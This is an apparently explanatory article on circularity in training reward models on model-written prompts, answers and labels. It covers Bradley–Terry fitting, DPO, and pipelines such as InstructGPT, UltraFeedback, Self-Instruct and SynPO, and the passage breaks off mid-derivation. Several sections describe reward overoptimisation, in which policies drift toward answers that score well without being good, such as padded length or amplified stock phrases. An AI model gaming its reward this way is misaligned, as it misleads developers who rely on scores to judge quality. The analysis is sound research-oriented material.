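# Circularity when language models write the prompts and answers that train a reward model

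## How reward models are trained and which parts language models now write

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. After its first training on internet text, a language model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Nobody has a formula for a helpful reply, but people can usually say which of two replies they prefer. Developers therefore collect many such comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and adjust the language model until its answers score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the reward model as a proxy objective, meaning that its score stands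 in for preferences that no one can write down directly.

In early systems, people judged which answers were better. Language models have written the answers almost from the start, and they now write many of the prompts and often do the judging too. This makes the process partly circular. Models produce the data used to train a reward model, the reward model is used to train another model, and that model may produce the next round of data. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some argue that it distorts the reward model, which ends up measuring how closely an answer resembles the output of the models that produced its training data. Others argue that a reward model should learn from model-written answers because those are what it will have to score. Still others argue that the outcome depends on how much information still comes from outside the models, such as human labels, real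 users' prompts or test results. Assessing these positions requires knowing which steps a language model can perform.

### From preference pairs to scores

Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better (the chosen answer) and the other as worse (the rejected answer). For example, the prompt might be "Why is the sky blue?" Answer A says that air scatters blue light more than red, and answer B says that the colour is reflected from the sea. A labeller picks A. The pair records only that choice, without grading the answers, giving a reason or showing how much better A is.

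Most reward models turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the chance that a labeller prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

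Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training looks for network weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That means minimising the following loss, averaged over all pairs, with $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the network currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the scores imply a 69% chance that a labeller picks A. The labeller picked A, so the loss is $-\log 0.69$, about 0.37. If the labeller had picked B, the loss would have been 1.17, and training would have pushed the gap in the opposite direction, more than twice as strongly.

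The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and a score has no meaning on its own. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by their human labellers averaged 0. The gap is larger when the labels are more consistent, whether or not they are right. If 69% of labellers pick A and 31% pick B, the best-fitting gap is 0.8; if 99% pick A, it is about 4.6. The loss has no term for whether an answer is true, who wrote it or who chose between the answers, so a physicist's verdict enters the sum in the same way as a chatbot's.

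### From scores to a policy

The policy is the language model in training. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The danger is overoptimisation. A reward model is accurate only for answers that resemble its training data, and a policy under enough pressure will drift to answers that score well without being good. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting and maximise

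$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and the expectation runs over prompts and the policy's own answers to them. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the starting one, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

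This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose answers A and B have the scores above, and the starting model gives A 20% of the time and B 80%. At $\beta = 1$, the odds of A grow by a factor of $e^{0.8}$, about 2.2, and its probability rises to 36%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{8}$, nearly 3,000, and A's probability rises to 99.9%.

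The same arithmetic amplifies small errors in the scores. If a reward model adds 0.3 to any answer that contains a favoured phrase, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the odds that the ideal policy gives such an answer, rather than an otherwise equal one without the phrase, rise twentyfold. The starting model also matters, because an answer it gives almost no probability needs a very high score to appear.

Rafailov and colleagues then rearranged the solution to express the score $r$ as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the scores of two answers to the same prompt are subtracted, so the policy's probabilities can go into the Bradley–Terry loss and the policy can be trained directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO), and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*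 (2025) credits it with simpler implementation and steadier training. The reward is now implicit in the policy but still comes from the pairs, so questions about who wrote them apply to DPO as they do to a separate reward model.

### Where a language model can enter

A language model can supply the prompts, answers and labels used to train a reward model. The prompts determine which subjects the training covers. They can come from users, paid writers, existing question sets or a generator, meaning a language model that writes prompts or answers for a dataset. The answers determine which contrasts the reward model can learn from. For example, if no answer in the data cites a source, no pair of answers can teach it that citing one is good. The labels determine which answer in each pair counts as better. They may come from people, from tests with known results, or from a judge, a language model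 that developers ask to choose the better answer.

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Rafailov and colleagues note that the existing model is often the same fine-tuned model from which the policy starts. The reward model therefore begins with whatever that model has learned about text, before it is trained on any pairs of answers.

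### Pipelines in order of increasing circularity

RLHF has depended on model-written text since its early use in chat assistants. For InstructGPT, customers using OpenAI's online test interface wrote most of the prompts, and contractors wrote the rest. Contractors had to write the prompts for the very first models because users seldom sent instructions to plain GPT-3. The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI's own models wrote the answers to each prompt, and contractors from a team of about 40 ranked four to nine of them. A ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt produced 6 to 36 pairs. The 6-billion-parameter reward model started from a GPT-3 model that had already trained on the contractors' sample answers.

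People thus controlled the prompts and judged the answers, but they could choose only among answers written by a descendant of GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also report that some of the answers came from policies already trained against a reward model, so by 2022 there was a small loop in which one reward model influenced the training data for another. The human labels were also noisy, with two contractors agreeing 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for contractors inside it.

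*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labels with scores from GPT-4. It drew 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. Some of these contain questions that people wrote, such as TruthfulQA, or prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. Two others, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, consist largely of model-written prompts and supplied about 10,000 each, a little under a third of the total. For each prompt, four models picked at random from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer, producing 255,864 answers in all. GPT-4 then scored the four answers side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The scores yielded 340,025 preference pairs.

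The pool included small and large models from the same family so that a family's style would appear in both good and bad answers and could not serve as a sign of quality. It also included GPT-4, so by chance alone GPT-4 graded its own answer against three others for roughly a quarter of the prompts.

To check GPT-4's labels, Cui and colleagues had three students judge 400 pairs of answers, drawn from UltraFeedback and three test sets, as win, tie or loss. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, slightly more than the students agreed with one another (between 54.7% and 58.1%), and it matched their majority vote in 68.6% of cases. On ordinary writing and question-answering, GPT-4 was therefore about as good a substitute for a student as another student. On reasoning tasks, GPT-4's verdicts diverged from the students', and the correct answers worked out by an expert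 closely matched the students' judgments. The sample was small, but it suggests that GPT-4's labels are weaker where answers can be checked for correctness.

The team's reward model, UltraRM, started from Meta's LLaMA2-13B. Trained on GPT-4's scores alone, it picked the human-preferred answer 66.8% of the time on average across four human-labelled datasets. Adding human preference data raised the average to 71.0%. Nearly all of the gain came from three datasets whose training portions UltraRM had trained on. On the fourth, WebGPT, which UltraRM never trained on, accuracy rose only from 65.1% to 65.2%. UltraRM learned the habits of particular groups of labellers from the human labels, but there is little sign that it learned much of general use beyond what GPT-4's labels had supplied.

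Both pipelines need someone to collect prompts. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had a model write those too. They started with 175 tasks written by themselves and their labmates, each with one worked example. At every step they showed GPT-3 eight task instructions, six from the human set and two that GPT-3 had written earlier, and had it continue the list. A new instruction joined the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. This filter removes repeated wording but rarely catches the same idea in different words. "Write a short poem about autumn" and "Write a short poem about winter" share five words of six and score 0.83, so the filter would drop whichever came later. It would keep "Compose six lines of verse on autumn",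 which asks for much the same thing as the first.

GPT-3 generated 52,445 instructions from the 175 seeds, about 300 for each human-written seed, along with 82,439 worked examples. One of the paper's authors checked a random 200 instructions, each with one example. Of these, 92% described a valid task, but only 58% had a correct output. When the team asked for inputs to a grammar-checking task, GPT-3 mostly produced grammatical sentences, so the team had it choose the label first and then write a matching sentence.

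Self-Instruct produces instructions with one answer each, and Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The dataset has no preference pairs, but it matters here because a model can use the method to write tens of thousands of prompts from a page or two of human examples. A fully model-written preference dataset would then need only a second answer to each prompt and a judgment of which answer is better.

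SynPO supplies both. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, applied it to two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, in repeated rounds:

1. The model learns to write a prompt from three keywords, using 18,000 seed prompts as examples. It then receives keywords from random web paragraphs and writes about 50,000 new prompts per round.
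2. The current policy answers the new prompts.
3. A second copy of the model, which has learned to rewrite the policy's answers into something closer to a reference answer, revises them.
4. The revised answer becomes the chosen one. The rejected one is the answer that the original, untrained-by-SynPO model gives to the same prompt.
5. A small scoring model discards pairs in which the two answers score too much alike. Each round adds 10,000 of the surviving pairs to the training set, and the policy trains on the accumulated set with SimPO, a relative of DPO.

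The rewritten answer is labeled as better because of how the pair was made, not because anyone directly compared the two answers. Every consistent difference between the rewrite and the original, in substance or style, therefore counts as an improvement unless the scoring model's scores contradict the label.

After four rounds, the Mistral model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 user prompts, had risen from 6.6% to 34.0%. Self-Rewarding Language Models, a method in which the model grades its own answers, reached 26.1%. Llama 3's win rate rose from 5.4% to 32.1%. These figures call for caution because GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the opponent on that benchmark, and it also wrote the reference answers for the 18,000 seed prompts. Gains were smaller on tests with fixed correct answers, where the average rose from 58.2 to 61.4 for Mistral and from 63.3 to 68.3 for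 Llama 3. On grade-school mathematics, Mistral got worse (34.7 to 31.1) while Llama 3 improved (51.9 to 55.7). Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the scoring models, because the Llama run used a much larger one that was better at rejecting wrong answers. The two runs also had different base models, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

SynPO is the closest of the four to a closed loop, but it depends on outside sources. The seed prompts came from UltraFeedback, the reference answers from a much stronger model, the keywords from the web, and the filter from reward models that other groups had trained. The rounds still improved on the seed data. On Llama 3, the best win rate the team could get from the seed data alone was 24.6%, against 32.1% with SynPO.

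### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Most methods for making synthetic data also depend on outside sources. Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, found that the majority use existing models to gather prompts and sample answers, then filter out the poor ones. Quality usually comes from sampling a large, strong model, and variety from starting with a large seed dataset.

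Lambert reports that language models now write new prompts, modify old ones, produce answers, give the feedback that becomes preference data, and filter the results. Model-written answers have largely replaced human ones as examples for models to imitate. For preference data, academic studies find that model-made labels perform about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage, and mixed schemes such as Skywork-Reward-V2 use both. Lambert also thinks that filtering and fresh human data largely prevent model collapse, the deterioration that can follow from training repeatedly on model output. Some recent systems, including Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are also trained on feedback that comes directly from a teacher model, without preference pairs or human judgments. The student model writes an answer and is rewarded or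 penalized for each word according to the probability the teacher assigns to it.

Laboratories publish little about the mix of data they train on, but Anthropic has described the kinds it uses. Its January 2026 announcement, *Claude’s new constitution*, introduces the document that sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. According to the announcement, Claude uses that document to construct synthetic training data, including conversations, responses in line with its values, and "rankings of possible responses", all of which can be used to train future versions. These data include prompts, answers and labels. The announcement does not give proportions or specify whether the rankings train a separate reward model.

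Language models also helped write the standard that the judge applies in this arrangement. The acknowledgements in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credit several Claude models with feedback on drafts and, in many cases, with first-draft text. People wrote most of the document, revised it over several rounds and took comments from outside the company, so it still conveys human judgement. But it does so in a limited way, because a single text of about eighty pages replaces a very large number of separate human verdicts.

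| Pipeline | Prompts | Answers | Labels | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | People: users and contractors | OpenAI's own models | People: about 40 contractors | GPT-3, fine-tuned on human-written answers |
| UltraFeedback (Cui and colleagues) | Mixed: human-written and model-written | 17 models | GPT-4 | LLaMA2-13B |
| Self-Instruct (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-3, from 175 human seed tasks | GPT-3, one per example | None | No reward model; GPT-3 trains on its own examples |
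| SynPO (Dong and colleagues) | The model itself, from web keywords and 18,000 seed prompts | The model itself, before and after revision | Fixed by construction, then filtered by an outside scoring model | No separate reward model; Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B |
| Claude, 2026 (Anthropic) | Claude, in unstated proportion | Claude, in unstated proportion | Claude's rankings under a mostly human-written constitution, in unstated proportion | Not stated |

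## The view that model-written data distorts reward models

In each pipeline that trains on preference pairs, from InstructGPT to SynPO, language models wrote most or all of the answers. Critics say that the reward model is therefore untested on kinds of answers the language models do not write, and that it treats those models' habits as signs of quality. They also say that its errors carry over into the next round's data, because a policy trained on its scores often writes the answers for the next reward model.

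Different researchers make different parts of this argument. Zhao (2026) makes the argument about coverage in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, which says that the way developers build the pairs determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) make the argument about habits in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds that standard RLHF pipelines "inadvertently magnify subtle data artifacts into misaligned preference signals". Havrilla and colleagues make the argument about later rounds in their survey, though they want better synthetic data rather than less of it. Some builders of reward models share the worry. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Skywork AI's researchers suspect that reward models are brittle mainly because preference datasets are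 "often narrowly scoped, synthetically labeled, or lack rigorous quality control".

### Features that every answer shares

The simplest reward model describes an answer by a list of features $\phi(x,y)$, such as whether the answer is correct, how long it is and whether it opens with a certain phrase. The score is a weighted sum of these features, $r(x,y) = w \cdot \phi(x,y)$. Real reward models also end in a weighted sum, but a large network computes the features.

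For a preference pair, let $\delta = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$ be the difference between the features of the chosen and the rejected answer. The Bradley–Terry loss becomes $-\log\sigma(w\cdot\delta)$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_w = -\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot\delta)\big)\,\delta.$$

Each training step therefore moves the weights only along $\delta$. If both answers in a pair have the same value for some feature, that feature's entry in $\delta$ is zero and its weight doesn't change. If this is true of every pair, the weight keeps its initial value, however many pairs there are.

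Suppose one generator writes all the answers and opens each with "Great question!". A correct answer has the features (1, 1), for correctness and the phrase, and an incorrect one has (0, 1). The difference is (1, 0), so training adjusts the weight on correctness and leaves the weight on the phrase at its starting value, say 0.4. Testing on more of this generator's answers wouldn't reveal the problem, because they all get the same extra 0.4. The weight matters once a policy sometimes omits the phrase. Of two equally good answers, the one with the phrase then scores 0.4 higher, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the ideal policy multiplies its odds by $e^4$, about 55. If the weight had started at −0.4, the policy would have divided the odds by the same factor. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights during training, would pull the phrase's weight towards zero, but this assumes that the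 phrase is harmless.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved a general version in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. For linear rewards with fixed features, they showed that the error in the fitted weights shrinks as comparisons accumulate. They measured that error with the matrix $\Sigma$, the average of $\delta\delta^\top$ over the pairs, where $\delta$ is the difference between the two answers' features. $\Sigma$ is zero in any direction where paired answers never differ, so the guarantee doesn't limit the error there. In their example with four possible answers, a policy that picks the highest fitted score falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. With a "pessimistic" policy, which marks down answers that the data cover poorly, the gap shrinks toward zero as data grow. Zhu and colleagues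 regard the KL penalty in InstructGPT as a practical way to add this pessimism.

If this is right, a reward model should lose accuracy when it scores answers from a different generator. Adding more pairs from the original generator should not fix this, but adding pairs in which the missing feature varies should. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes this loss of accuracy, giving the example of a reward model trained on answers in the style of Alibaba's Qwen models that then has to score answers from Meta's Llama.

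The derivation is weakest where it treats features as separate items on a list. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one training pair changes the score of an answer outside the training data. If the network's internal representations $h$ stay fixed, the change is proportional to

$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \rangle.$$

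Whatever the two training answers share still cancels. But features overlap inside a network, so leaving out "Great question!" may make an answer's representation more or less similar to those of the correct answers. Training can then shift the answer's score even though the phrase never differed within a training pair. Training the whole network introduces further terms, which Razin and colleagues acknowledge are hard to interpret because they depend on the architecture.

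Their experiments suggest that the overlap often helps. They wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, trained reward models to prefer agreement, and tested them on paraphrases. Separate reward models ranked every paraphrase correctly. The implicit reward models that DPO trains got about 2% right, because they depend more on the exact words. So a reward model can correctly score wording it has never seen, and the strongest form of the claim, that an untested feature means a bad score, is false. But the paraphrases kept the meaning of the original answers, which made them an easier test than new kinds of answers. For new kinds of answers, the preference data don't guarantee a correct score, and the outcome depends on what the base model already represents.

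### Habits that win comparisons

Now suppose that the phrase appears in some answers and not in others. Among pairs in which nothing else differs, the answer with the phrase wins 65% of the time. Only its weight $w$ matters here, and the average loss is

$$-0.65\log\sigma(w) - 0.35\log\sigma(-w).$$

This is smallest where $\sigma(w) = 0.65$, so $w = \ln(0.65/0.35) \approx 0.62$. That weight describes the labels accurately, but it causes trouble when a policy trains on it. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the phrase by $e^{6.2}$, about 490. If the starting model used the phrase in 50% of its answers, the ideal policy uses it in 99.8%, and a starting rate of 1% rises to 83%.

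In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove that when raters prefer $y$ to its alternative with probability $p$, the ideal policy gives $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. They put the usual range of $\beta$ at 0.01 to 0.1, which raises preferences to between the 10th and the 100th power. In one of their examples, people have no strong preference between two synonyms. If raters preferred one word by 55 to 45, its share of uses would rise from half to 88% at $\beta = 0.1$, and to nearly 100% at $\beta = 0.01$. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) likewise warns that policy optimisation can magnify errors that look minor when the reward model is fitted.

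However, amplification works the same way on good features. If correct answers win only 65% of comparisons because labellers are careless, then by the same arithmetic the policy is correct 99.8% of the time. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this. In the human-labelled dataset they train on, raters disagree 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of that to random error. In that case, sharpening the majority's choice acts like a vote. The critics therefore need a reason to expect labels to favour features unrelated to quality.

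Curci and colleagues supply one. They study delta learning, a shortcut in which a larger model writes every chosen answer, a smaller one writes every rejected answer, and nobody judges the pair. Suppose the larger model shows some stylistic feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$. Someone who sees only that feature can guess which answer is the chosen one with accuracy

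$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

Collecting more pairs does not reduce the bias. A habit that both models share equally does not help distinguish their answers, however common it is.

A bias that looks trivial can still matter. If the larger model uses "Great question!" in 50% of its answers and the smaller one in 35%, the phrase alone identifies the chosen answer 57.5% of the time, slightly better than chance. But among pairs in which exactly one answer has the phrase, the chosen answer is the one with it 65% of the time, as in the example above. A reward model that could use only this phrase would give it a weight of 0.62, and the ideal policy would go from using it in 50% of answers to using it in 99.8%.

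Curci and colleagues tested this by taking the preference data for a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, and having fixed pairs of models rewrite the answers. The original data, which used many generators and a judge, raised the model's average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while the fixed pairs left it slightly lower than before. For one pair, a classifier given only the formatting marks in answers to arithmetic problems separated chosen from rejected answers almost perfectly. The fixed pairs also had no judge, so the team tried nine generators without a judge to separate the effect of variety from that of judging. This data beat the average fixed pair for three of the four models they trained, but did much worse than the judged data. The team used DPO on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They did not alter the stylistic features directly, so the link from style to poor performance is an inference.

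The claim about habits is easy to check in other datasets. If it holds, a classifier given only the style of the answers should predict the recorded choices better than chance. A trained policy should use the favoured phrase much more often than the chosen answers did. A reward model's score should also change when another generator expresses the same content. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) gives the standard for this last test, which is that the link between an answer's content and its true reward should stay the same whoever wrote or labelled the answer.

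The 65% example assumes that nothing else differs within a pair, which is rarely true. Suppose that every chosen answer is correct and uses bullet points, and every rejected answer is incorrect and does not. The feature difference is (1, 1) in every pair, so both weights receive the same gradient and finish equal if they start at zero. A wrong answer with bullet points then scores as well as a right answer without them. If the two features don't always occur together, training can separate their effects, and bullet points keep weight only for the preferences that correctness doesn't explain.

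Using many generators breaks up some of these pairings. Curci and colleagues prove that the stylistic signal averages out if selection depends only on quality and style is unrelated to quality across the pool. But if stronger models generally write longer answers, adding more models will not remove the link between length and quality. Zhao describes how such a link can mislead. Annotators prefer detailed answers because the short ones omit important qualifications, and the reward model learns that length predicts preference. When the policy is optimised against that reward model, it pads its answers, and length is no longer the fair guide to quality that it was in the training data.

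The example also assumes the 65%, but labellers could choose differently. If they ignore the phrase, pairs that differ only in the phrase split evenly and its weight is zero, however often the generators use it. If they dislike it, the weight is negative. Model-written answers therefore create the distortion only when the labels favour the generators' habit, which happens automatically when developers label answers by which model wrote them. Skywork AI's remedy addresses the labels. People verify a set of annotations, and language models use these as guidance when they curate the rest. The company reports that its reward models, trained on 26 million pairs selected this way, led on seven benchmarks.

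### Errors that return as data

Havrilla and colleagues point out that when one model both generates the data and trains on them, the quality and diversity of one round's data directly affect those of the next. As the stock phrase example shows, an overrated habit could then go untested in later rounds.

Before training, the policy used "Great question!" half the time. If it wrote two answers to each of 10,000 prompts, about 5,000 pairs would differ in the phrase. After training, it uses the phrase 99.8% of the time, and only about 40 pairs would differ, so labellers who find the phrase irritating have almost no chance to show it in their choices. Even if labellers are indifferent to the phrase, a sample of 40 pairs would typically put its fitted weight off by about 0.3 through chance alone. At $\beta = 0.1$, that error is enough to raise or lower the policy's odds of using the phrase by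 a factor of more than twenty.

Suppose the new labellers are indifferent to the phrase, so its fitted weight is exactly zero. If the KL penalty still measures drift from the original model, the ideal policy returns to using the phrase half the time, but if it measures drift from the latest policy, the ideal policy stays at 99.8%. In that case, getting back to 50% in one round would require the phrase to lose 65% of its comparisons. If the labellers also favour the phrase as much as before, the odds of using it rise by another factor of 490.

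If this claim is right, favoured habits should become more common and answers less varied with each round, and both changes should slow when the data include answers from outside the loop. Model collapse would be the extreme case. Havrilla and colleagues describe a related loss of variety within a single training run. As a model trained on grade-school mathematics, the share of problems it solved at the first attempt kept rising, while the share it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked early and then fell. Other work in their survey found that training on more varied solutions improved results over many attempts, so the loss is not inevitable.

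The calculation assumes that each round reaches the ideal policy, but real training usually stops well short of it. It also assumes that the latest policy writes both answers. In SynPO, the original model supplies every rejected answer. About half the pairs would still have the phrase in only one answer, but that would nearly always be the preferred answer unless the revision or the filter caught the phrase.

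## The view that model-written data is what reward models need

Supporters of model-written data argue that a reward model should learn from the kind of answers it will score, and language models write nearly all of those. They also argue that a model can often pick the better of two answers even when it could not have written that answer itself, so its labels can be better than its writing. A model can also write requests that are too rare to collect from users.

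### Matching the answers a reward model will score

To see how much a mismatch can cost, sort answers into kinds, and let $p(k)$ be the share of kind $k$ in the training data, $q(k)$ its share among the policy's answers, and $e(k)$ the reward model's error rate on it. The error rate that matters while a policy trains is

$$\sum_k q(k)\,e(k) = \sum_k p(k)\,\frac{q(k)}{p(k)}\,e(k).$$

Suppose refusals make up 1% of the training answers but 20% of the policy's. A reward model that misjudges every refusal and nothing else has an error rate of 1% on its training data and 20% in use. If the policy had written the training answers, every ratio $q/p$ would be 1 and the two error rates would be equal. Mistakes about text that the policy never writes would not affect the error rate in use.

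The match lasts only until training changes the policy, so developers need fresh data. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) objects to human labels partly because they describe the answers of older, weaker models and so go out of date. Replacing them is also expensive. Lambert's RLHF textbook chapter, *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, puts the 2026 price of a preference label at about a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a model judge.

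This argument is for on-policy data, meaning answers from the policy now in training, rather than for model-written text in general. UltraFeedback's answers came from 17 models, so they are off-policy for almost any model trained on them. The argument is also no reason to trust a model's labels, or to prefer its prompts to those of real users.

### Judging as an easier task than writing

The case for model-made labels rests on the idea that judging answers is easier than writing them. Suppose a model answers 60% of some set of questions correctly. It writes two independent answers to each, and when exactly one is correct, it picks that one 80% of the time. Both answers are correct in 36% of cases and exactly one is in 48%, so the answer it picks is correct in $0.36 + 0.48 \times 0.8$, or 74%, of cases. Training on those choices could therefore improve the model without outside help. If it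 chose at random, the figure would stay at 60%, and if it picked the correct answer only 40% of the time, the figure would fall to 55%. That last case is realistic for some questions, because a model that has learned a false date is likely to write it and also to prefer answers that contain it.

Model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) replaced human votes on pairs of chatbot answers with a model judge's labels, which matched the votes 68% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. But Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model-made labels have low noise and high bias. Noise matters less because it averages out. If nine people label a pair independently, and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right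 90% of the time. Asking a biased judge nine times helps less, because it mostly repeats the same mistake.

Wang and colleagues trained a judge without human preference labels by making pairs of answers in which they knew in advance which was better. They took 20,582 reasoning prompts that people had written to a chatbot. Mixtral, an open model, answered each prompt, and this became the chosen answer. Mixtral then wrote a similar prompt and answered that. The second answer became the rejected one for the original prompt because it was fluent and on topic but answered the wrong question.

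A model then judged each pair 15 times, explaining its reasoning. The team kept one explanation that reached the intended verdict, discarded pairs with no such explanation, and fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on the rest. Mixtral wrote the first round of judgements, and each newly trained judge wrote the next round.

After five rounds, the judge's score on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers, had risen from 75.4 to 88.3. The same training on human-labelled pairs from the HelpSteer2 dataset reached 87.0, although a conventional reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8. Most of the gain came on difficult chat (58.9 to 84.2) and safety (69.2 to 91.5). Reasoning rose only from 78.5 to 81.0, even though every training prompt was a reasoning prompt. That fits how the team made the rejected answers, which taught the judge to notice when an answer misses the question more than to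 find a faulty step. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a starting model that already reflects human preferences reasonably well.

Later work has relied more on reinforcement learning. *J1* (2025) describes judges trained on synthetic pairs with rewards for correct and consistent verdicts. *ConsistRM* (2026) derives its labels from the consistency of the model's own verdicts. This removes random errors but can preserve a systematic bias. According to the comparison in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), other open judges still learn from a stronger model or human votes.

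### Requests that few people make

If one prompt in 10,000 concerns some unusual task, a training set of 33,000 prompts, the size of InstructGPT's, would contain about three examples of it, whereas a language model can write a thousand. Wang and colleagues add that developers can tailor synthetic data to particular safety rules or grading criteria.

Their experiments support using targeted data. Pairs about safety raised the judge's safety score from 69.2 to 87.0, and pairs about grade-school mathematics raised its reasoning score from 78.5 to 83.0. However, the safety labels came from people and the mathematics labels from known solutions, so these gains do not show that models can cover a new subject on their own. A generator's thousand requests may also differ from what the rare user would ask, as GPT-3's inputs did for the grammar-checking task in Self-Instruct.

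### Learning from the gap between two weak models

Delta learning, the shortcut that Curci and colleagues criticise, needs neither a judge nor a strong model to write the answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested it in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* on Tülu 3 8B, an open model that had not yet had preference training. The standard recipe for that model used answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 of scoring by GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues instead had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B write every rejected one.

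The policy's average score across 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 using the standard data. The 3B model itself averaged only 57.5. Pairing answers from the 1.5B model, which averaged 45.8, with answers from a 0.5B model still raised the policy's average to 59.3. Model size also predicted answer quality well, with GPT-4o preferring the larger model's answer in 80.5% of the pairs.

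A smaller experiment shows how a policy can go far beyond its training examples. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After it learned to imitate answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs where the answer with three headings was preferred to the one with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. The policy had learned to move in the direction of the difference, toward more headings. That is useful when the preferred answer differs in quality, but the critics' stock phrase would spread in the same way.

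Geng and colleagues also prove a result for a simple classifier, which sorts points by the side of a plane they fall on. Let $\theta^*$ be the direction of the correct plane. A classifier's accuracy depends only on $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between its own direction and $\theta^*$. Call this $\alpha_0$ for the student, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the teachers that supply the chosen and rejected labels, $y_c$ and $y_r$. Each training example $x$ moves the student in proportion to $(y_c-y_r)x$. On average, this points along the difference between the teachers' unit vectors, whose component along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$. The component is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better, however poor both are. The rest of the movement is noise, and the guarantee of improvement requires

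$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle u_0,\; u_c-u_r\rangle,$$

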